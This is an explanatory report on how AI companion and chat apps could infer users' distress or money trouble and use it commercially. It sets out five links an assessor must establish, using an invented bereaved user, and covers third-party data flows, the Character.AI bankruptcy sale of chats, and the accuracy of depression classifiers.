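# Emotional profiling in AI chat and companion apps: inferring distress, targeting offers and the harm to vulnerable users

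## What emotional profiling in chat apps is and what an assessor must show

Emotional profiling means inferring a person's mood, distress or attachment from their behaviour and using or storing the result. In a chat app, that behaviour is mostly what someone types, when they type it and how soon they come back. People tell chatbots about bereavement, illness and debt, and the companies that run the chatbots earn money from those same people. Whether these disclosures affect how a company sells to its users has to be established for each product, which is fairly hard because most of the relevant systems run on the company's own servers.

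### The products and their users

An AI companion, such as Replika, Character.AI or Talkie, is a chatbot with a lasting character, designed for a continuing relationship with the user. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is designed for tasks and questions, though people also turn to it for emotional support. The two are technically similar. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, describes a companion as a large language model, the same kind of system that runs ChatGPT, with three added layers: a persona, a memory store and human-like cues such as typing indicators and pauses.

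California and New York both define companion apps in law. California's Senate Bill 243 covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's law covers systems that remember the user between sessions, raise emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exempt customer service bots and products marketed for efficiency, but Rijo notes that they otherwise classify a product by its function rather than its marketing label. A general assistant that has a long memory and often asks how the user feels could come close to meeting New York's definition.

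Most emotional use seems to happen in general assistants. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 10% of adults said they use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Emotional support use was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). RAND found that 19% of adolescents and young adults asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed in November 2025, up from about 13% early that year, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

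Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much larger figure, classifying 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users" based on a May 2026 survey. That definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, and amusement was the most common purpose. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with a chatbot, and 20% had turned to one when lonely. These shares are roughly 9% and 5% of all US adult internet users, which are close to Pew's figures.

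Of Elon's group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. Among all US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI (7% among under-30s). These figures are hard to reconcile with Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), in which 35% of 1,000 respondents had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Verasight's question named no apps, so some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT. In any case, an assessment that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of the people who confide in a chatbot.

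### How the products earn

Companies that run these apps have four main sources of income or advantage: subscriptions, in-app currency for buying extras, advertising, and data. Character.AI, for instance, has a free basic plan and a paid plan at $9.99 a month. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites, so companies have to cover the cost of serving the rest in other ways.

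MiniMax, the Chinese AI developer behind Talkie (Xingye in China), published the app's revenue by source in the draft document for its Hong Kong listing. From January to September 2025, the app earned $11.2 million from advertising, $6.6 million from subscriptions and $1.0 million from top-ups of in-app currency. It earned nothing from advertising in 2023, but advertising made up three quarters of its revenue in 2024. The app averaged about 20 million monthly users in the 2025 period, and 1.39 million people paid at least once. That works out to around 56 cents of advertising revenue per monthly user over the nine months, and $5.44 from each person who paid.

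These sources of income give a company slightly different incentives. MiniMax books advertising income when a user views or clicks an advertisement, so this income grows with engagement, meaning the minutes, messages and return visits a product gets from its users. Subscriptions and currency reward upselling, which means persuading someone to buy a more expensive plan or an extra feature. Data seldom appears as a line in the accounts, but it brings in money indirectly by improving the models and the targeting of advertisements. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, notes that all five companion apps it examined mention using user data to train AI and acknowledge tracking for advertising. General assistants have the same sources of income, and ChatGPT, which was free of advertising for a long time, now carries it.

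None of this requires emotional profiling, since a company can sell subscriptions without knowing anything about its users' moods. The revenue figures establish a motive, but an assessor needs much more evidence than that.

### The five links

To show that a product reads a user's emotional or financial state and profits from it at the user's expense, an assessor has to establish five things:

1. The user discloses or reveals something.
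2. The system infers a state from it.
3. The system keeps the inference or passes it on.
4. A commercial decision depends on the inference.
5. The user ends up worse off.

Denise, an invented user, lost her husband in April and, on one income, has fallen two months behind with the rent. She talks to a companion app most nights on the free plan. She is vulnerable in the sense used here because her circumstances make it harder for her, at least for a time, to protect her own interests.

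Denise's disclosures are easy to identify because she states them. She tells the character that the flat is too quiet, and a few days later she asks for help with an email to her landlord. She also reveals things that she never states. She writes at two in the morning, her messages have grown longer, and she no longer mentions friends. An assessor should record what she states separately from what her behaviour reveals, since she decided to mention the rent but did not decide to disclose her sleeping hours.

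The system then has to conclude that the user is in a particular state, such as grief or financial stress (difficulty meeting expenses or debts, whether stated by the user or inferred by the system). The result might be a label in a database, a score, or a line in the app's notes about the user. A sympathetic reply is weak evidence that any of these exists, because a language model can produce condolences from the conversation alone without storing anything for another part of the business to use.

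Next, the assessor must show that the inference could reach the system that selects offers. An inference that is lost when the session closes cannot explain an offer Denise sees on Thursday, though it might explain one that appears ten minutes later. So the assessor looks for the memory store, the advertising profile, or the outside firm that receives a record of what happens in the app.

On Thursday the app offers Denise a yearly plan so that her character can "be there every night", and beside the chat she sees an advertisement for a short-term loan. This doesn't yet prove that the app targeted her, because every free user may have got the yearly offer that day, and the lender may have bought space across the whole app. The decision to show her these depends on the inference only if she would have seen something else had the system not inferred that she was grieving and short of money.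 The usual way to check this from outside is a paired-persona test, an audit that runs simulated users who differ in only one trait and compares what the product shows them. The assessor would run two versions of Denise, only one of them a widow, and repeat the test often enough to rule out chance.

Showing harm also requires a comparison, because Denise must be worse off than she would have been with whatever the app offers users it has not profiled. If she takes the loan at a rate she would have refused in a better month, she has lost money. A yearly plan that she buys in a bad week and regrets may be a smaller loss. But if the app used its guess about her finances to give her a discount, every link would hold except the last one, harm.

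An assessor can report partial findings, as long as they say which links the findings cover. For example, a stored label that no sales system reads may be a serious privacy problem, but it isn't evidence that anyone sells to bereaved users. Regulators already ask about the links separately. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they process what users type, use or share personal information from conversations, make money from engagement and measure negative effects. The FTC was mainly concerned about children and teenagers.

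### Topic, state and exploitation

Suppose Denise asks about rent arrears and sees an advertisement for a tenants' advice service. The app has reacted to the topic, and a law student who asked the same question would see the same advertisement. Now suppose she asks for a soup recipe and sees a loan advertisement because the system has inferred that she is short of money. Here the app has reacted to an inferred state, which it continues to use when she changes the subject.

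Exploitation is narrower. It means using her state because it makes her easier to persuade, and in a way that harms her, for example by holding the loan offer back until the hour when she is lowest. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Software that maximises sales may learn that certain offers sell well after midnight to users who write long messages, and so exploit grief even though no file contains the word "grief". An assessor will then probably find no intention and will have to argue from effects.

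In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an app is responding to a user's topic or to their emotional state, mostly because some topics reveal the state. A person who asks how to sleep after a husband's death has disclosed both. Responding to the topic alone can also do harm, as when an app advertises an expensive loan beside a question about arrears. An assessor can vary topic and state separately by having a bereaved persona ask about soup and an untroubled one ask about arrears, then checking which of them is shown the loan.

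A company can use an inference of distress to protect a user or to sell to them. Elon University published a written answer from a person with bipolar II disorder who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they hide from their family and therapist. The system has to recognise such a message before it can respond with a crisis line. The same label might also trigger a placement exclusion, a rule that keeps advertisements out of certain kinds of conversation, or it might reach a sales system as a sign that the user is receptive. Sellers would want the label because, as the British charity Money and Mental Health explained, people who feel low also have low defences and are open to the promise that buying something will help. A flat ban on inferring distress would therefore prevent the crisis response as well as the sales technique. It is more useful to find out which parts of the company can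 read the label, and for how long.

### The Facebook document of 2017

The precedent that people in this field cite most comes from social media. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described a confidential 23-page document two Facebook executives had prepared for one of Australia's four largest banks. The newspaper reported that Facebook could work out from posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". The document covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14. It also charted the week, with Monday to Thursday for building confidence and the weekend for broadcasting achievements.

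Facebook confirmed part of this and denied the part that mattered most. Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) accepted that a researcher had done the analysis and that an advertiser had received it. But the company said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis had never served to target advertisements, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. It conceded only that the research had bypassed its internal review. (The Australian wrote that Facebook had admitted it was wrong to target children. The words it quoted from the company admit a "process failure", which is less.)

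The dispute revived in 2025. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) told the US Senate that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years as a policy director at Facebook. In her account, the company combined posts, deleted posts, private conversations and data from brokers to understand a person's emotional state, and sold advertisers access to people in that state. She pointed to a 2016 marketing guide and a patent on inferring traits such as emotional stability, though a patent does not prove that the company used the method. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*, Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed her testimony as "divorced from reality" and repeated the 2017 statement.

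Later evidence has somewhat weakened that statement. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted internal messages in a letter to Meta. In one, a Facebook vice president asks whether the company really cannot confirm that it does not target people by insecurity or by how they feel. The deputy privacy chief answers, "That's correct, unfortunately." So senior staff doubted that they could make the denial in those terms. The messages do not show an advertiser picking out insecure teenagers, and neither the letter nor the newspaper traced a loss to a particular advertisement. Of the five links, the document supports disclosure and inference, and Facebook admitted passing on the findings in aggregate. It is still disputed whether any commercial decision depended on a teenager's mood.

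Aggregation is also a weaker defence than it sounds. A bank that learns on which days young people are trying to build their confidence can run its campaign then, without targeting any individual. The company's statement could be accurate even if advertisements were timed to teenagers' moods. The same would be true of a chat app that told advertisers at what hour its users feel loneliest.

### What conversation adds to clicks and likes

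Facebook had to guess users' circumstances from their online activity. A click on a page about rent arrears may come from a tenant, a landlord or a journalist, whereas Denise gives the sum, the date and the reason. Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation* contrasts the sporadic clicks and page views that social media drew on with the anxieties and secrets that users continually tell a companion. In Elon's survey, 39% of the companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 41% had used it for major financial questions, though the examples given were investments and big purchases rather than debts. Only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private.

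A chatbot can also ask users questions. If Denise's message is ambiguous, the character can ask how she is sleeping or whether money is tight, and a kind question like that produces better data than observation alone. Context can build up over an evening, too. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) reported that Microsoft was planning an advertising feature for its Copilot assistant that would draw on the whole session, not just the latest prompt.

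An assessor has to read the chatbot's answers as well as the advertisements around them, because a sponsored recommendation, a product the chatbot suggests because someone pays for the suggestion, may look to Denise like advice from a friend. On a social network, the advertisement appears in a slot next to friends' posts, and an auditor can photograph the slot. In a chat, the character that was told about the funeral can also recommend the product. Jacobin gives the example of a companion that has data on its user's stress and inserts a link to hiking boots when the user is most ready to buy. This was a prediction, not a report of an existing product.

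## Tracing who receives the conversations

An assessor who suspects that an app used Denise's grief to sell her something should first find out who has her messages. That means listing what the app asks for at sign-up, logs while she chats, keeps in its memory and sends to other companies. Privacy policies cover all of this, but usually in loose terms, because companies want room for practices they may adopt later. The app's screens and network traffic are better evidence of what it does now.

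### What companion apps ask for and keep

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, looked well beyond the best-known apps. In October 2025 they searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI companion", "AI girlfriend" and "AI boyfriend", and collected up to 249 results per search. They kept apps that advertised a lasting character, open-ended conversation and AI-generated replies, except those whose characters mainly do tasks, which left 489 apps.

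The findings about data come from only 30 of the 489 apps. The researchers took the ten apps with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten at random from the other 90%. In December 2025 one researcher used a phone to sign up for each app, create a companion, send scripted messages and then try to delete the account. The team read the apps' policies the following month. Because the sample leans towards popular apps, its counts can't simply be scaled up to all 489.

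At sign-up, 23 of the 30 apps asked for more than a name and age. Seven asked which gender the user wanted to talk to, and seven asked about sexual or romantic interests, with options such as "forbidden love" and "domination". A few apps rewarded users for giving further details. Linky AI gave in-app currency to users who supplied photos, height, weight and occupation, and PolyBuzz heavily discounted its currency for users who linked a credit card. The researchers did not report any sign-up question about distress or debt, though knowing a user's occupation would help a company guess how much money they have.

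Brigham and colleagues found privacy policies for 27 of the apps. Nineteen of the policies stated that the company collects users' interactions with companions. The other eight may well cover these interactions under broader wording. CHAI's policy, for example, covers personal information that users "voluntarily provide", which could easily include a chat. Nine policies explicitly allowed the company to train AI models on what users write or upload, and another 14 used vaguer language about improving the service. Only Grok's gave users a way to refuse training and keep using the app. Eleven warned users against putting personal information in their chats, or at least against doing so if they objected to the company processing it. Tolan, which presents its characters as friends, forbids users to submit any personal data.

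App stores also publish a privacy label for each app, based on what the developer declares. Character.AI declared 18 types of data on Apple's store, the most in the sample, and said it used six of them to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Only one of the apps that asked about sexual orientation or interests declared that it collected "sensitive info", Apple's category for such data. An assessor should therefore check that a label is accurate before relying on it.

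Memory is harder to inspect. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saved memories, which a user has asked the chatbot to keep, from reference memories, which the provider's system infers from past chats. If Denise asks the app to remember her sister's birthday, that is a saved memory. If the system infers from her chats that she lives alone and sleeps badly, it has come much closer to emotional profiling. Users can generally view and delete saved memories, but may have no way to see the inferred ones. An assessor can mention a bereavement in one chat, then ask something neutral in a new chat some days later. If the bereavement comes up, the system kept a record of it. Its absence from the reply doesn't rule out a record, because the system may have one that it didn't use.

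### How to capture the traffic

An assessor can record everything a chat website sends from the user's browser, because it passes through the user's own machine. Jazlan and colleagues did this in April 2026 for 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, using a procedure simple enough to copy.

They opened a new account on each site under a test name and typed the same message, "pregnancy test near me". The message reveals a health concern and implies a location, and because they typed nothing else, they could trace any leak back to it. A test message for Denise's case might mention a dead husband and two months of unpaid rent. Adding an invented word, such as a made-up street name, would help because it could not turn up in the traffic by chance.

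The researchers recorded every request from the moment the page loaded until the chatbot finished replying. They unpacked the recordings before searching them, because websites compress and encode much of what they send, and a plain search for "pregnancy" would miss most of it. They then searched for the content of the chat, including the message, parts of the reply, keywords, and the chat's title, web address and identifier. They also searched for details that identified the test user, namely the name, email address, account number and browser cookies.

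They also searched for hashes of these items. A hash is a fixed string of characters computed from data such as an email address. Nobody can read the address from the hash, but the same address always produces the same hash, so two companies that both have the address can use the hash to recognize the same person. SeaArt, for instance, sent TikTok a hash of the test user's email address.

The last step was to identify the owner of each receiving domain. Jazlan and colleagues counted a recipient as a third party only if it had a different owner from the chatbot. By that definition, Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai had no third-party recipients. This is less reassuring for Gemini than for Duck.ai, because Gemini sent chat titles to Google Analytics, and Google runs a large advertising business. An assessor concerned with the use of chats for selling should record transfers within a company as well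 as between companies.

### What left the 20 chatbots

The other 17 chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and 12 of the 20 loaded advertising services. SeaArt contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session. Fifteen chatbots sent out the address or identifier of the chat, though the paper's breakdown by chatbot seems to include Gemini, so the strict figure may be 14. Three of the 15, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service.

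Session replay records what a web page displays and what the visitor does on it, so that the site's owner can play the visit back. Companies use it to find confusing menus and broken buttons, but on a chat page it records the conversation. Clarity received the exact message about the pregnancy test from all three sites, along with parts of the replies and the user's name and email, which the page displayed. The companies could have set Clarity to mask this text or left it off the chat pages.

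A chat title alone can reveal a sensitive topic. Many chatbots name each chat after its first message and put the name in the page title, the text on the browser tab. Advertising and support tools collect page titles by default. Kimi's chat titles reached Google's advertising service DoubleClick this way, and Claude and Manus sent theirs to Intercom, which provides the customer-support window on their sites. A title like "Rent arrears after bereavement" would reveal to the recipient that Denise is bereaved and behind on her rent.

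An identifier refers to one conversation, even though it is usually a meaningless string. If the chat has a shareable link, anyone with the address may be able to open it. Even if the chat is behind a login, a recipient can use the identifier to connect events to the same conversation, such as a visit at two in the morning and a click on a subscription button. The risk increases when the same company also receives something that identifies the person. Character.AI sent the test user's email and IP address to Statsig, a service for testing new features, and sent Meta a cookie that serves as an advertising identifier. The researchers saw Character.AI send third parties the address of the chat, but no conversation text.

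Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary mode. In those modes, the researchers found no content or identity reaching any third party, and only three outside companies received any requests. These providers can evidently run a chat without the tracking. Character.AI and PolyBuzz offered no such mode.

All 20 companies' privacy policies said in general terms that they may collect and use data for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight named none of the recipients that the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named some outside companies but not Clarity, the one that received the conversation.

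These results come from one short session per site in Chrome. Safari and Firefox users may be less exposed because those browsers have built-in tracking protection that Chrome lacks. The results also cover only websites. Brigham and colleagues studied phone apps but did not capture their traffic. Capturing it requires routing the phone's connection through a computer that decrypts it, and some apps block the connection when they detect this.

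A browser recording that shows no data going to other companies doesn't prove that the chats stay private either. The company can still pass data on from its own servers, which the recording can't detect, and its staff may be able to read the chats. Jazlan and colleagues saw hints of how sharing from a company's servers could work. ChatGPT's page sent data in the format of two outside analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to an address belonging to ChatGPT itself. Outsiders can't see what happened to the data after that.

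### Why a data flow is not yet profiling

Suppose the assessor finds Denise's message about the rent in a recording sent to Clarity. This shows that the company passed on raw text, which supports the first of the five links, disclosure. It doesn't show that anyone watched the recording, that any software inferred she was grieving or short of money, or that anyone changed an offer because of it.

An assessor can learn somewhat more by searching the traffic for labels that describe the user's state. Jazlan and colleagues did not look for these labels; they looked for things that the test user had supplied or the site had generated for the chat. A test persona might write only about a quiet flat and sleepless nights, without ever typing "grief", "lonely" or "low income". If one of these words turns up in the traffic, attached to her account and absent from the chatbot's replies, some system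 probably inferred it. Finding no such labels would prove little, though, because many would stay on the company's servers.

### Character.AI's chats as an asset for sale

A company can also hand over its users' conversations all at once by selling the business. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the assets included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

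Many of those accounts must have been dormant. The app had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to a court filing that Smalley (2026) described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The old conversations of people who had stopped using the app were still on file.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address and, for users the company had flagged, an internal risk score. The scores are the most interesting item for an assessor because they are the company's stored judgements about its users. Neither Hong nor Constantin reported what the scores measure. A score for suicide risk would be a stored inference of distress, while a score for breaking the site's rules might have nothing to do with emotion.

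Users had reason to think this could not happen. Constantin quotes the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, read the policy as a whole and called it "ambiguous" because it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. The office also found that the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" when users asked whether their conversations were private. Smalley reported that the office wanted a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, and one was appointed on 18 November.

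Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object later (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They set nine conditions for any buyer and wanted users' opt-outs to remain binding after a sale (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). On 5 November the company filed a 48-page model contract for buyers of the app that included none of the nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

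The company then chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The judge approved it on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. It formally objected to the sale, mainly because the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, though no buyer had them yet.

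Reports of the sale give three different prices because they refer to different things:

| Amount | Bidder | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, plus some liabilities | Smirks and Pangs | Opening bid for the app and its user data |
| Over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" | Smirks and Pangs | Winning bid for the platform |
| $20 million | Disney | Separate deal for a licence to some intellectual property and certain legal claims |

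The two larger figures come from *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026), published on 2 December, the day after the auction. Nobody has put a price on the chats alone. The winning bid, which also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, works out at less than $2 for each US account not registered to a minor.

In the same announcement, the company denied selling user data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Someone attached to a companion would indeed lose a good deal if the new owner started with an empty database, but the new owner's current purpose doesn't limit what it may do with the chats later. The announcement mentions a commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" but no restriction on reuse or resale.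 The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around 31 December.

The company also said that no under-18 users' accounts or data would go to Smirks and Pangs. This partly meets the states' main concern, but they objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, and a 19-year-old's account may contain three years of those. A child who signed up with a false birth year may also count as an adult.

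Excluding the chats from the sale does not remove them from the models, which are part of the purchase. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a model can retain personal information from its training data. The states asked the court to exclude both the sensitive chats and the models trained on them. If the court refuses, the buyer could receive a model partly trained on a teenager's conversations without receiving the teenager's account.

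## Testing what a system can infer about distress and money trouble

Outsiders can seldom test how a company's own system draws conclusions from users' messages, so assessors have to start from studies in which people donated their chats and answered questions about themselves. In those studies, models inferred users' country and gender fairly well. They estimated depression well in one favourable setting but poorly from ordinary ChatGPT histories. The evidence on financial stress is limited.

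### From signals to labels

The plainest signal is a fact the user states, such as Denise's unpaid rent, which a system only has to record. A request can also reveal a lot that the user never states. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help with a sick-leave email to her manager. From that request alone, a model can guess her role at work, how she gets on with the manager and something about her health.

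How and when a person writes can also signal distress. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada who donated their chats and completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more means at least moderate symptoms, and 195 people reached it. Those 195 held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the others. They used words like "I" and "my" more often (31 per 1,000 words compared with 25) and slightly more absolute words, such as "always" and "never". About 2.2% of their chats concerned loneliness, compared with 0.8% for the others.

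Some patterns show up only across sessions. The people with more symptoms had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their chats. They did not simply have longer conversations, so length seems to be a weaker signal. A change in Denise's habits since April may reveal more than the habits themselves, but Sehgal and colleagues compared people with one another and did not follow anyone's symptoms over time. They also point out that people write at night because of shift work or caring duties as well as low mood.

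Voice gives a system pitch, pace and pauses to analyse as well as words. It also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. The accuracy results that follow come from words, not tone of voice, so they are weak evidence of what an app can infer in voice mode.

A company can turn these signals into a label in several ways. One is to train a classifier on chats from people whose state is already known, for instance from a questionnaire. The software adjusts the weight it gives to each feature of the text until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. It can then score new users with little computation. Sehgal and colleagues used a simple classifier based on categories of words.

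A company can also skip the training and give a language model the chat history with an instruction such as "rate this user's financial stress from 1 to 5". *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used prompts like this to predict age, gender and country. Asking the model for two or three sentences of reasoning before its answer made it more accurate. This method is probably the easiest to audit, because the instruction and the answer are readable text that the company may have logged.

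A readout of the model's internal activity is harder to find. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a small added component can learn to turn them into a score. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) added such a component to Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, and retrained the model to produce a depression score instead of a reply. A company could also attach a readout to the chatbot it already runs and score every message as it arrives. The score would never appear in the conversation, so an assessor would need access to the code or the database to find it.

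Finally, a model can write a note about the user that later sessions load. ChatGPT does this in a limited form. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In its own tests, OpenAI rated the notes 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The company says it keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

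ChatGPT also acts on distress within a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), a router detects signs of acute distress and passes that part of the conversation to a different model. So at least one very widely used product infers distress, stores some of what it infers and changes what the user gets, with the stated purpose of protecting people.

### One exchange and the profile it could yield

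Suppose that at 1:52 on a Tuesday morning Denise asks her companion what she can make with rice and half an onion. The character suggests fried rice and asks what is keeping her up. She answers that she never sleeps now, that cooking for one is pointless anyway, and that payday isn't until Friday. She mentions neither her husband nor the rent, but a system could still fill in a profile:

| Possible entry | Basis | Another explanation |
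|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | "Cooking for one" | Her family is away this week |
| Recently lost a partner | The word "now", together with cooking for one | A child has left home |
| Low mood | "Never", "pointless", the hour | She has just finished a late shift |
| Short of money until Friday | Few ingredients, the mention of payday | She hasn't been shopping |
| Open to personal questions at night | She answered the character's question | Politeness |

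All five entries are plausible, and the last might interest a sales team most. A real profile may attach a confidence figure to each entry, as Monteiro and colleagues' tool does. In one illustration, the tool gives 78% for the guess that a user feels work pressure while sick. Such figures are the model's own estimates, and nobody has checked them against the user's life, so an assessor shouldn't read them as accuracy rates.

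### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of distressed people whom a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people who aren't distressed whom it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who are distressed, and it depends heavily on how common distress is.

If 200 of 1,000 users are distressed, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 160 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 800, or 80 people, so two thirds of its 240 flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are distressed, the same classifier flags 8 of them and 99 others, and about 7% of its flags are right.

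The states that OpenAI has counted are much rarer than that. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users show certain signs in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
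| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first row represents about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Some people belong in more than one row.

If 0.15% of users show a sign, that is 150 in every 100,000. The classifier in the example would flag 120 of them along with 9,985 other users, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. It would need a specificity of about 99.94% to bring precision back to two thirds. OpenAI makes the same point with a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

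Wrong flags take up reviewers' time if people have to check them. A very small team at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing chats it had to read, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Raising the threshold for flagging a chat reduces wrong flags but misses more people in danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of safeguards missing people in this way. A missed alert can mean that the system didn't recognise the danger, or that it did and a later step failed.

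Newer figures give little indication of how common distress is. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week by September 2026, but the company's May 2026 account of its safety summaries gave no new rates. Multiplying the 2025 rates by the new user count would assume that the users and the product hadn't changed. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that people seek advice in about 15% of chats, but many people who want advice aren't distressed.

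OpenAI counted emergencies and strong attachment. A widow who sleeps badly and worries about the rent probably wouldn't appear in its figures. Ordinary distress is far more common. A quarter of the people Sehgal and colleagues studied had at least moderate symptoms of depression, although they were paid volunteers rather than a random sample of users. For a user like Denise, the version of the example with 200 distressed people is more realistic than the version with 10.

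### Depression

Papers often report an AUC (or AUROC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Sehgal and colleagues' best classifier, built from ChatGPT histories, reached 0.591. It flagged 49% of the people with at least moderate symptoms. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had such symptoms, compared with about 25% if people were flagged at random. The researchers concluded that the classifier was too weak for screening.

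Tieleman and colleagues did much better with Ash, a chatbot that people use for mental health support. All of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They studied 3,953 users who had completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire similar to the PHQ-8, before their first conversation. The model estimated each user's score from their first week of chats, typically about 80 messages. On 422 users whose data was not used in training, it reached an AUC of 0.88, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. Its estimates were off by about 4 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 27.

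The precision was 91%, mostly because about 80% of the test group scored 10 or more. A system that flagged everybody would have had a precision of 80%. The specificity was measured on only 83 people. The model also tended to overestimate mild cases, and it put only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right band. Even if its sensitivity and specificity held in a group of 1,000 people, 200 of them distressed, it would flag 184 of the distressed people and 288 others, so 39% of its flags would be right.

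The studies differ in too many ways to show why one worked better. Ash's users came to talk about their mood and sleep, while ChatGPT's users also asked for recipes and help with code. Tieleman and colleagues retrained a large language model, whereas Sehgal and colleagues used much simpler features of the text. A stronger model might well infer more from the same ChatGPT histories.

Neither study covered a companion app. Denise's nightly conversations probably resemble those on Ash more than a typical ChatGPT history, which would make her easier to profile. But companion users often play roles, and a system may wrongly attribute a character's grief to the user.

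### Personality

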